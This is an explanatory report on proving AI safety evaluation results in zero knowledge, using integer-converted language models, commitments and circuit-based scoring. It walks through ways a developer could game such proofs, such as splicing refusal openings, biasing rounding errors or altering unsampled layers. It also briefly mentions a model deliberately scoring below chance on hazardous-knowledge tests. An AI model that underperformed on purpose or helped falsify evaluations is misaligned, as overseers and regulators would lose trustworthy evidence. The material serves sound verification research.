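# Which AI Safety Evaluations Can Be Written as Arithmetic Circuits for Zero-Knowledge Proof

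## What a zero-knowledge proof can state about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything about the secret data that makes it true. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s and have recently begun applying it to neural networks. The secret in that case is usually the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input.

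A developer may report that a model it will not publish has passed a safety test, such as refusing a list of dangerous requests. A regulator, a customer or a rival government would like to know whether this is true, and has reason not to take the developer's word for it. But the developer does not want to hand over weights that cost a great deal to train.

The usual checks on a hidden model give only partial assurance. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, observe that developers report their own models' performance, that audits rely on documents the developer supplies, and that independent retesting often fails because outsiders cannot obtain large proprietary models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, writes that an outside evaluator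 who tests a model over the internet cannot confirm that it is the model the developer later serves.

States that signed an agreement on AI would face the same problem with less initial trust. The European Union's AI Act already singles out general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that regulators rely on developers to report the figure themselves. They compare this with arms control, where nuclear safeguards include inspections and environmental sampling, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification regime. They argue that a technical means of checking has to exist before negotiations begin. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches terms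 that negotiators might then adopt. Developers would commit every saved version of a model to an independent body without revealing it, and would deploy a system, even internally, only after it had passed a standard suite of evaluations. Someone would have to show that a model had passed the suite without letting outsiders see the model.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that attaches to a model's reply a proof that a particular set of weights produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) begins with ordinary users, who cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted another model, and also mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists uses that include detecting a tampered server inside the laboratory and letting a regulator confirm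 that a provider serves only approved models. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* connects such proofs to evaluations, because an auditor could tell whether the running model is the one that third parties tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

FlashProve proves which weights produced a reply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for proving facts about a training run, and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Neither project proves a safety evaluation itself. Whether a proof could also show that a model passed one depends on what kinds of statements a zero-knowledge proof can establish.

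### The parts of a proof

The prover holds the secret and makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. The statement is the public claim, with every public input written out, and the witness is the set of secret values that make it true. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a benefit open to anyone who earns less than $30,000. The threshold is public, the citizen's income is the witness, and the benefits office learns nothing about the income except that it is below the threshold.

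Taken literally, the statement in the example, "There is a number below 30,000," can be proved even by a citizen who earns $90,000, because zero can serve as the witness. The proof must also tie the witness to something outside it, such as a figure that the employer signed or a value that the citizen fixed before hearing the question.

A proof about a hidden model is tied to that model by a commitment, a short public value that binds its maker to secret data without revealing it. A common way to make one is to compute a cryptographic hash of the weights W together with a random number ρ, which gives a digest of fixed length. The commitment is binding because nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same digest. It is hiding because, without ρ, a verifier can't test a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing digests. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference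 of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the provider publishes a commitment to the model and sends each answer with a proof that refers to that commitment.

The basic relation for proved inference (inference is the running of a trained model) is then:

> There exist weights W and a random number ρ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W and F(W, x) = y.

The statement includes the public commitment C_W, the input x, the output y and the declared model F, which is the architecture with the weights left blank. The witness includes the weights, the random number and every intermediate value of the computation.

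An evaluation has the same form, with a score in place of the output. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving facts about a language model's training, the public part contains the declared architecture, training objective, test sequences, commitment to the weights and claimed score. The witness contains the weights and the activations, which are the values passed from layer to layer. Because the architecture is public, a developer who considers it a trade secret needs a different construction. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan for this case with a private specification.

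Practical systems prove that the prover *knows* weights satisfying the relation, which is stronger than proving that such weights exist. Existence alone is too weak because a commitment is only a few dozen bytes long, and there are vastly more possible models than possible commitments. For almost any behaviour, there are therefore some weights that show it and also open C_W, though no one could ever find them. FlashProve belongs to the family of zk-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), where "argument of knowledge" refers to this stronger requirement.

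Two of the three properties that cryptographers require of a zero-knowledge proof system are completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a system for proving the answers of language models, puts this soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one chance in 10³¹.

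The remaining property is zero knowledge. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only the public statement could have produced a fake transcript that no feasible test could distinguish from the real one. Because the fake contains no secrets, the verifier cannot feasibly extract any from the real transcript either. Sable's main proof lacks this property because it reveals certain values calculated from the model's internal numbers. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable as built suits models whose weights are already public.

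A verifier can check a computation without repeating it. In many current systems, the prover encodes the intermediate values as polynomials and commits to them, and the verifier asks for their values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier draws from a large enough set, a prover who committed to the wrong polynomial will almost certainly fail. With only 97 points to choose from, a wrong polynomial of degree 10 could pass one check with probability 10/97. Sable draws even its smaller challenges from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. The prover can also avoid interacting with the verifier by computing the "random" points as hashes of everything it has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The proof is then a file that anyone can check without the weights, even years later.

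### A model with two weights

These proof systems work on arithmetic circuits. An arithmetic circuit is a computation written as a fixed list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a prime p, which means dividing the result of each step by p and keeping the remainder. The prime 97 is far too small to be secure, but it is convenient for working by hand.

Suppose the hidden model is a single artificial neuron with weights 3 and −2, and the public input is 5 and 4. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96, so 95 represents −2. The products are 3 × 5 = 15 and 95 × 4 = 380. Dividing 380 by 97 leaves a remainder of 89, which represents −8. Adding 15 and 89 gives 104, which reduces to 7, the same result as 15 − 8 in ordinary arithmetic.

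A neuron usually then passes its sum z through a non-linear function, commonly max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. This is awkward for a circuit because "positive" has no meaning modulo 97. It has to be defined by convention, with 0 to 48 standing for themselves and 49 to 96 standing for −48 to −1. Addition and multiplication work the same wherever that boundary lies.

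The usual solution is for the prover to supply the answer r and for the circuit to check it. The equation r × (r − z) = 0 forces r to be either z or 0, and the circuit needs a further condition to determine which: r may equal z only if z lies in the range read as zero or positive, and r may equal 0 only if −z does. Without this condition, a prover who wanted the neuron to output 0 when z = 7 could put r = 0 and still satisfy the equation. With it, the prover must put r = 7, because 7 lies between 0 and 48 while −7, which is 90, does not.

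Checking that a number falls in a given range takes many operations if a circuit uses only additions and multiplications. Most systems instead use a lookup, which checks that a value appears in a fixed table. In the toy case, the table would have 49 rows, from 0 to 48. Sable uses one table of 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million, for all of its range and table checks.

The verifier of this small proof learns that the committed weights turn (5, 4) into 7. Since 5 times the first weight plus 4 times the second must equal 7, only 97 of the 9,409 possible pairs of weights remain. If the developer also proves that the input (1, 1) gives 1, the verifier can solve the two equations and find that the weights are 3 and −2. Zero knowledge guarantees only that a proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond what the statement implies, and here the two statements together determine the weights. Real models have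 billions of weights, and one reply reveals very little about them, but anyone drafting a statement still has to consider what it implies. A developer who wants to reveal less can prove that the output falls below some limit and keep the output itself in the witness.

### When numbers wrap around

Suppose a safety test multiplies the number of harmful answers by a severity weight, and a model passes if the result is below 50. This score is never negative, so in arithmetic modulo 97 the numbers 0 to 96 can all represent themselves. If a model gives 10 harmful answers with a severity weight of 12, its score is 120 and it should fail. But 120 leaves remainder 23 modulo 97, so a circuit that multiplies and then compares will accept the model because 23 is below 50.

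The remainder really is 23, and the proof of that fact is sound. The error is in the translation from the claim people care about, which concerns whole numbers, to the claim in the circuit, which concerns remainders. More range checks can fix this. If the circuit also requires that the number of harmful answers be at most 8 and the weight at most 12, the largest possible product is 96 and no result can wrap. The prover with 10 harmful answers then cannot produce a valid proof. Alternatively, the designer can use a larger prime. Modulo 1,009, the score stays at 120 and correctly fails the comparison with 50.

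This problem is common in real systems. Sable's prime is a little over 2.1 billion, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary hardware, but the intermediate sums of a language model come close to it. Solberg gives the example of adding 32,768 products of 8-bit integers, which can reach 2²⁹, about 537 million. A sum in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones, can reach twice that. Sable therefore bounds both sides of every relation to keep them below the prime. Other designs use primes hundreds of bits long, which are far larger than any intermediate value but make the arithmetic slower.

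Counts, like sums, can wrap around modulo p. Sable's lookup method in effect compares tallies of how often each value occurs, and it keeps the tallies modulo p. If a forbidden value occurred exactly p times, its tally would be zero and the comparison would miss it. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). That is hundreds of times the prime p, so a count could reach p, and Solberg splits the lookups into batches smaller than p to prevent this.

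### Four conditions on a safety claim

A developer can prove a safety claim with a zero-knowledge proof if every step is specified exactly, the length of the computation is bounded, the verdict is computed, and every input is public, committed or signed.

The requirement on inputs fixes the problem in the benefit example. A test question can be public, or the tester can commit to it. When the model receives outside material during the test, such as a reply from a web service, the service can sign it and the circuit can check the signature, since that check is also arithmetic. If the only source is the prover's own log, the proof doesn't establish that the logged events happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues raise the same concern about training, where a developer who makes all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for a run that never took place. Their design puts an auditor's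 device on the network cables to supply an independent record.

Exactness is hard to achieve because developers normally run their models in inexact arithmetic. Computers round floating-point numbers at every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 from left to right, and to 1 if the subtraction goes first. Solberg notes that results vary with the software routine and with how many requests the server handles together, and that a single changed token alters every token after it. "The model's answer to this question" therefore does not yet specify a single output that a statement can refer to.

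A circuit is a fixed list of operations, so it cannot keep running until the model finishes. Someone has to choose a maximum length and decide what counts as the result if the model reaches it. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens per request, and Solberg measured Sable on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. A claim about every possible input cannot be established by running the model a bounded number of times. It needs a separate mathematical certificate, like those that *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) proves valid for a secret system.

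A circuit can compute a verdict by comparing a score with a threshold or searching an answer for a given string. It cannot compute one that depends on a panel of biologists reading the answer and deciding whether it would help someone make a weapon.

Few safety claims meet all four conditions as people normally phrase them. "Our model refuses to help with biological weapons" meets none. A developer who wanted to prove something close to it might use this claim, which can be written as a circuit: "We know weights that open the commitment C_W. The whole-number version of the model with those weights, choosing the highest-scoring token each time and stopping after at most 1,024 tokens, answers these 500 committed requests, and a second committed model marks no more than two of the answers as harmful." This claim covers only 500 requests, and it describes a whole-number copy rather than the model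 that customers use. It also ignores the less likely answers that the model would sometimes give in normal service, and it relies on a program's marking, whereas the original claim left room for an expert's judgement.

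## Rewriting a language model as exact integer arithmetic

The native model, the version a developer normally trains and serves, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its answer can change with the order in which the computer adds numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) computes a long sum by splitting the terms among thousands of threads and combining the partial sums. The split depends on the multiplication routine (the kernel) and on the batch shape, which is the number and length of the requests the server processes together.

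Most of the resulting differences are harmless. Under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the highest-scoring next token, they change the output only when the highest scores nearly tie. But the number format is coarse enough to make near ties a practical problem. In bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, a model scores "I", which would begin a refusal, at 12.5625 and "Sure" at 12.5. If rounding lowers the first score by two steps, the model chooses "Sure" instead, and that token becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply.

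Systems such as Sable prove an integer model, a whole-number version of the original. Whole-number addition is exact, so the total is the same in any order, and the GPU can still split the work in any way. Each sum needs only one rounding, at the end. A circuit that imitated floating-point arithmetic would have to fix an order for every sum and check a rounding after every addition.

### One layer of Sable

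Solberg's main example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters in 64 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A row of 5,120 numbers, called the residual stream, represents each token between layers. Both parts take this row as input and add their results to it.

Sable stores the residual stream as 24-bit integers in units of 1/1,024, so the largest value is about 8,192. Before multiplying a row by weights, it reduces the entries to 8 bits, from −127 to 127, by dividing the whole row by the smallest power of two that makes every entry fit, then rounding. For example, in a row of 1000, −301 and 3, dividing by 4 leaves 250, which is too large, so Sable divides by 8 and gets 125, −38 and 0. Multiplying by 8 again gives 1000, −304 and 0, and the 3 is lost because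 fitting the 1000 into 8 bits requires dividing the whole row by 8.

To limit this damage, the conversion program first applies a fixed random rotation to the residual stream. The rotation spreads unusually large values over many entries without changing what the floating-point model computes. The program then also reduces each weight to 8 bits, with one power-of-two scale for each column of a weight matrix. Because each scale applies to a whole row or column, the circuit can add the products of 8-bit values exactly and apply the scales afterwards. These sums stay safely below Sable's 31-bit prime.

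The attention part begins by dividing the row by its root mean square, to give all rows a similar size. The circuit adds the squares exactly and looks up the reciprocal square root in a table. It then multiplies the row by weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for each token, rounds all three to 8 bits, and rotates the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens is the sum of 128 products of query and key entries and is always below 4.2 million.

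Attention uses the exponential function to turn these scores into proportions. A short list of additions and multiplications cannot compute that function exactly, so Sable uses a table with about 8.4 million rows. For each score, the circuit finds the gap to the largest score and looks up the exponential of minus that gap, in units of 1/1,024. The token with the largest score gets 1,024. If the only other token gets 256, the proportions are 1,024/1,280 and 256/1,280, or 80% and 20%. An exponential below 1/2,048 rounds to zero. The table has no rows for negative gaps, so the lookup also proves that no score exceeds the one the prover named as the largest.

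The circuit then averages the values, weighted by these proportions. Over a long text, the weighted sum could exceed the prime, so Sable adds the terms in blocks of 4,096 positions, which keeps each block's sum below 537 million. It rounds each of these sums before combining them.

The feed-forward part multiplies the row by two weight matrices and uses another table to apply SiLU, a smooth function similar to max(0, z), to one of the results. It multiplies the two results, reduces the product to 8 bits, multiplies by a third matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream. Any sum outside the 24-bit range is replaced by the nearest limit of that range.

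After the last layer, the model has a score for each of 152,064 possible next tokens. Under greedy decoding, the circuit checks that the chosen token has the highest score, with ties going to the lower token number. The prover already has the complete reply, so it can process the whole text in one pass and check every generated token. The statement also requires the reply to end at a stop token or at the maximum length. Otherwise, any beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid, and a developer could cut an answer off just before it became harmful.

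### Rounding as a checked relation

Division by a power of two occurs throughout the layer. As with max(0, z) in the two-weight model, the prover supplies the result, here a rounded number c, and the circuit checks it. For a whole number a and a divisor 2ᵏ, the condition is:

> 0 ≤ a + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏ × c < 2ᵏ

To check that c is 41 divided by 16, rounded to the nearest integer, the circuit computes 41 + 8 − 16c and requires a result from 0 to 15. The correct answer, 3, gives 1 and passes. An answer of 2 gives 17 and an answer of 4 gives −15, so both fail.

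Modulo the toy prime 97, however, an answer of 9 also passes, because 49 − 144 = −95, which is equivalent to 2. The circuit therefore needs a second check that c itself is small. In this example, limiting c to the range 0 to 6 leaves 3 as the only answer. Solberg sets bounds of this kind for each operation in Sable and proves that only one output can satisfy them. To test one of the bounds, Solberg built a proof with a wrapped number in the normalisation step. The verifier rejected the proof, but accepted it after Solberg removed the bound from both the prover and the verifier.

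Most rounded values require one committed number and two lookups each. The prover commits to about 638 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens.

Some inputs could also push a value outside the range that a step accepts; the SiLU table, for instance, stops at 16,384 in either direction. The integer model then has no defined answer, and an honest prover cannot produce a proof. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 long sequences built to provoke one, though someone who knew the weights could search for one. If the weights are public, anyone can rerun the model to confirm that the failure is genuine. If they are hidden, an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed or the developer was reluctant to prove an embarrassing answer, so a safety test should count a missing proof as a failed question.

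### What exactness costs in accuracy

The integer model predicts text less well than the original. Solberg measured this on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose from 5.151 to 5.580, or 8.3%. The decline is much smaller on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems. Solberg also converted two newer Qwen models, one of them a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

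| Model | Increase in perplexity | Same greedy token as native model | Loss on MMLU | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.9% | 88.7% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

Reducing a model to 8 bits does not by itself cause losses this large. FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that developers already use to serve models, raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B by only 0.7% and kept the same greedy token at 95.5% of positions. Much of the difference comes from how coarsely Sable stores queries and keys. When Solberg stored them in 12 bits, the perplexity gap shrank by 37%. A more precise exponential did not help. The 12-bit version would exceed the circuit's current bounds, and Solberg estimates that a provable version would take 1.3 times as long to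 prove for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

The 86.3% agreement was measured with both models reading the same Wikipedia text at every position, so it doesn't measure how one changed token affects later ones. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, the two models would give identical 20-token replies only about 5% of the time. Chat replies are probably more predictable than encyclopedia articles, so the real share of identical replies may well be higher, but many longer replies will still diverge. The benchmark scores change so little because differently worded solutions can reach the same answer.

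They can also hide a change in behaviour. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B sometimes starts to reason aloud instead of answering directly. The native model did this on 92 of the 1,319 problems and the integer model on 527, yet accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Refusal rates might change too, because a refusal often depends on how an answer begins. Solberg's benchmarks cover text prediction, knowledge and mathematics, so they don't measure how large that change would be.

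### Serving the integer model or measuring the gap

A safety score proved with Sable applies only to the integer model, because the proved statement doesn't include the original BF16 weights. If those weights are public, anyone can run the published conversion program, which takes under four minutes for Qwen2.5-32B, and check that the result gives the same commitment. Outsiders can't do this when the weights are hidden, so a developer could commit to an integer version of a different, safer model, and every proof about that model's score would still be valid.

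The most direct remedy is to serve the integer model to customers, and Solberg built an engine that does so. With one request at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens per second on the GPU used for the proofs, compared with 21.0 for BF16 and 25.3 for FP8. With 32 requests at once, it generated 428.5 tokens per second, compared with 542.0 for FP8. It took 1.24 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, compared with 0.46 for FP8. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, but the developer would have to accept a slightly worse model than the one it trained.

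The alternative is to keep serving the native model and measure how often the two versions get different results on the safety test. Suppose the proof shows that the integer model gave at most two harmful answers to 500 requests. If the two versions' results differ on at most ten of those requests, the native model gave at most twelve harmful answers. But counting the differences requires running the native model, which the proof does not cover, so either an auditor with access to that model has to do the count or outsiders have to trust the developer's figure.

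FlashProve has the same issue because it also proves an integer model. According to Solberg, the integer model's greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These gaps are smaller than Sable's, but they were measured on a different model. FlashProve's developers have not published results on task benchmarks such as MMLU.

### How long a proof takes

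Proving one run of a large model now takes minutes. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens through a model two and a half times as large, and FlashProve can prove runs of a model with 400 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Tokens in the run | GPU | Proving time | Hides the weights |
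|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | about 223 s | Yes |

Solberg divides the proving times by the number of tokens and the number of parameters that act on each token. On that measure, Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, and FlashProve's speed is within Sable's range. Part of the improvement comes from newer GPUs. The systems also prove different things. zkLLM approximates the non-linear steps without defining exactly which integer function the server should run, and Sable saves work by leaving out zero knowledge.

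Generating Sable's proof takes about 50 times as long as running the same integer model and costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 135 MiB, and a single processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Proving a text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents. The time per token is nearly the same at both lengths, although attention accounts for about half of the work at 16,384 tokens.

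FlashProve is practical for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick because the model is a mixture of experts. It uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the prover's work grows with that number rather than with the total. Before the first request, the developer takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and can then use that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. Razzaq reports that one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together, and 17 when it handles them one at a time. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and Pogorelec reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving on eight GPUs, or 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

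The rate of 111 tokens per second counts every token that passes through the model. By default, as Solberg points out, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the greedy choice that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 tokens in about 223 seconds, or one every nine seconds. One token per proof is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers. Proving a written answer of 200 tokens this way would take 200 proofs and about half an hour.

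FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but its rule is looser than greedy choice, so several replies to the same question might pass and a developer could present the most harmless one. FlashProve also has no stopping rule like Sable's, so a reply that the developer cut short would pass as complete. For an evaluation of written answers, these differences in what is proved matter more than the difference in speed.

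Less detailed figures are available for two commercial systems. Lagrange Labs says its open-source system DeepProve makes proofs up to 60 times faster than the previous best system and checks them 671 times faster. These ratios can't go into the table without the earlier system's time and hardware. The company's working examples include GPT-2 and Gemma-3, and examples with larger Llama-class models are still in development. The startup Attestable has announced a system that accepts up to 16,000 tokens and also converts matrix multiplications to integers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls the token limit and the integer conversion temporary limitations and describes its benchmarks as alpha results from one H100.

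### Checking native arithmetic within a tolerance

Another approach keeps the native model and allows for its rounding errors. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes such a system, which is separate from Anthropic's project despite the name. The developer's server runs as usual while added software records the values that enter and leave each block of computation. Afterwards, the prover commits to the record and proves that a random sample of blocks is correct. For each sampled block, the circuit recomputes the output from the recorded input and accepts the recorded output if it is within the error limit the developer published for that operation. Each block is recomputed from its own recorded input, so rounding errors from an honest run don't accumulate in the comparison.

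The resulting statement concerns the model that customers use. In tests on five models, Song checked 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows from other operations, and the error limits rejected no honest result. The system is still slow. Song reports that a proof on Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, takes 450 seconds of GPU time.

Sampling cannot guarantee that every block is correct, so the statement sets thresholds. By default, the blocks outside the error limits must account for less than half of the total compute, and fewer than half of the generated tokens may break the rule for choosing tokens. Song acknowledges that a provider could keep its errors just below these thresholds on every reply and still be accepted.

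The thresholds determine the number of samples. Song allows for a cheating provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts and limits its total chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt can have at most about a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of success. If half the blocks are wrong, each sample has a one-half chance of missing the problem, and about 105 samples are enough. Song takes that many from each of three pools, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 2,073 samples in total and 6.6 times the proving work. By the same formula, a threshold of one in a thousand would require about 73,000 samples from each pool. Few replies have that many tokens, so checking every token would be simpler.

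These thresholds suit a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because the substitute would get nearly every block wrong. But a safety verdict can depend on a few tokens. Suppose a model would comply with a dangerous request, and the developer replaces the first five tokens of its answer with the beginning of a refusal. The model will then probably continue refusing. If the complete refusal has 60 tokens, only 8% of them break the rule, which is within even the 10% threshold. Repeating this on every question could give a perfect refusal score to a model that would otherwise always comply. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system does not aim to prevent.

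Requiring every token to follow the rule would not be enough if some errors in the computation were still allowed. The token scores come from the last layer, so a developer could produce any token they wanted by changing that layer's recorded output at a few positions, which would be a tiny fraction of the total computation.

Even if the prover checks every block, the error limits leave a smaller opening for cheating. Ordinary rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but a dishonest developer could choose errors within the limit at each of 64 layers so that they all favoured the same token. This would probably change the outcome only where two tokens already had similar scores, as in the earlier example of "I" and "Sure".

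A check that takes much less computation is available, but only to an auditor who is allowed to hold the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a native model's internal values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The auditor reruns the model and compares fingerprints. The comparison is approximate because it has to tolerate different hardware and different orders of summation.

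### Proving only some of the layers

A developer can also keep the exact integer model and prove only a random selection of its layers. The prover first commits to all the intermediate values, so it cannot change them after learning which layers the verifier will check. Song notes that this sampling reduces the computation needed for the proof, but that the existing prototype is not zero-knowledge.

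If a proof covers 8 randomly chosen layers of a 64-layer model and the developer has altered 32 layers, the chance that the proof misses all the altered layers is about 1 in 420. The chance of missing a single altered layer is 7 in 8, and altering one layer is enough to turn a harmful answer into a refusal.

Suppose a test of 500 requests permits two harmful answers and the model gives twelve. To pass, the developer must falsify ten of them, altering one layer in each. If the verifier randomly selects new layers to check for each answer, the chance that all ten alterations go undetected is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. If the developer instead computes the selections by hashing its own commitments, it can make a trivial change and try again, and will succeed after about four attempts on average. A verifier who supplies the random choice after the commitment prevents these retries, but the 26% chance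 remains. Proving all 64 layers of every answer removes that chance but takes roughly eight times as much computation.

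## Scores on a fixed set of test inputs

A proof of the complete integer model establishes one answer to one prompt. To prove a test score, the developer has to mark many such answers and add up the marks. In the simplest case, the test has a public list of prompts x₁ to xₙ with reference answers a₁ to aₙ, the model uses greedy decoding, and a program S gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The claim that the model passes at least k of the n items is then:

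> There exist weights W, a random number ρ and answers y₁, …, yₙ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W, F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, and S(y₁, a₁) + … + S(yₙ, aₙ) ≥ k.

The same commitment covers all n runs, so the developer cannot answer each question with whichever model handles it best.

The circuit compares the total T with the pass mark k using a range check, which requires T − k to lie between 0 and n − k.

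Counting passes is safer than counting failures, because an item without a proof then scores 0 and can only lower the total. With a limit on failures, such as "at most two harmful answers", the developer benefits from leaving out a harmful answer unless the circuit requires a score for every item.

### How much of the result to reveal

The answers can be part of the public statement or part of the witness. In Sable they are public, so the marking program doesn't have to be a circuit. Anyone can check the proofs and then mark the answers with ordinary software.

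*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a public bundle of answers also lets readers calculate measures that the developer did not report. For example, the overall accuracy of a face recognition system can conceal much better results on white and male faces. But competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model. In a safety test, the failed answers might also contain instructions that nobody should publish.

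To keep the answers private, the developer moves them into the witness and does the scoring inside the circuit. South and colleagues describe another circuit that checks all the separate proofs, confirms that they refer to the same weights, and outputs only the score. Someone then has to audit the scoring code, because readers can't check its results against the answers.

A developer can reveal still less by proving only that T is at least k. Answering whether T reaches several different values of k on the same test reveals more. In a test of 500 requests, nine well-chosen values are enough to find T exactly.

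### Scoring rules as circuits

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. The model runs once per question, and the scoring rule picks the answer letter with the largest logit, the model's raw score for a possible next token. With four options, the circuit needs three comparisons to find the largest. Solberg marked MMLU this way, outside the proof. Evaluators can use the same rule to test for hazardous knowledge in subjects such as virology or computer intrusion.

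On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a low score is reassuring, but a model can score low even if it knows the answers. Guessing gives about 25%, so a model that scores 5% probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. The statement being proved should therefore set both a lower and an upper limit on the score, and require a proof for every item. Even then, the score doesn't measure whether the model could guide someone through a procedure in its own words.

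Converting to integers can also change the chosen letter. On a sample of MMLU questions, Solberg found that it shifted the gap between the two most likely letters by about 2 nats on each of three models. A gap of 2 nats makes one letter about seven times as likely as the other. The median gap was 8.3 nats for Qwen2.5-32B but under 6 for the two Qwen3 models, so a shift of that size changed more of their answers.

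Another rule measures the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester supplies, usually as the loss, which is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is log 16, or about 2.77. The circuit needs tables for exponentials and logarithms. Because the model doesn't generate any text, a small rounding difference can't change one token and then the rest of the answer, as it can under greedy decoding.

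A tester could use this rule to check whether a model has memorised a private document, or how readily it would produce a known harmful text. The result depends heavily on the exact wording. If a model gives each token of a 60-token refusal a probability of 0.9, the whole refusal has a probability of about 0.2%, even though the model might refuse every time in slightly different words.

Exact string matching requires a generated answer and a test for equality. For each pair of characters, represented as numbers, the circuit computes the difference d. The prover supplies a number e, and the circuit sets b = 1 − d × e and requires d × b = 0. If the characters match, d is 0 and b is 1; otherwise, b must be 0. Modulo 97, for instance, a difference of 5 needs e = 39, because 5 × 39 = 195 leaves a remainder of 1. The product of the b values is 1 only if every character matches.

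This rule suits a test in which the model holds a password and the prompt is designed to extract it. The test does not detect a leak if the model gives the password backwards or with a space after each letter.

Pattern matching checks whether a phrase appears anywhere in the answer. The circuit can do this with a table that gives the next stage of a partial match for each current stage and next character. An answer of 1,000 characters then takes about 1,000 lookups, which is negligible next to the 108 billion that Sable needs for a text of 4,096 tokens.

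Many simple refusal tests check whether a response contains a phrase from a list, such as "I can't help". They would count "I can't help admiring your ambition. Start by heating the mixture" as a refusal, and they would miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

Running code against unit tests is much harder to put in a circuit. A tester might use such tests to check whether a model can write a program that exploits a known software flaw. The circuit must reproduce a processor, including its memory and instructions, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge virtual machines to do this, but South and colleagues expect combining them with a hidden answer to be difficult, because the circuit must also check that every token of the program follows from the earlier ones.

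If the developer can show the program to an auditor, the auditor can run it. Either way, a program that needs a network connection or more time than the test allows counts as a failure, so the test may understate what the model can do.

### From digit classifiers to language models

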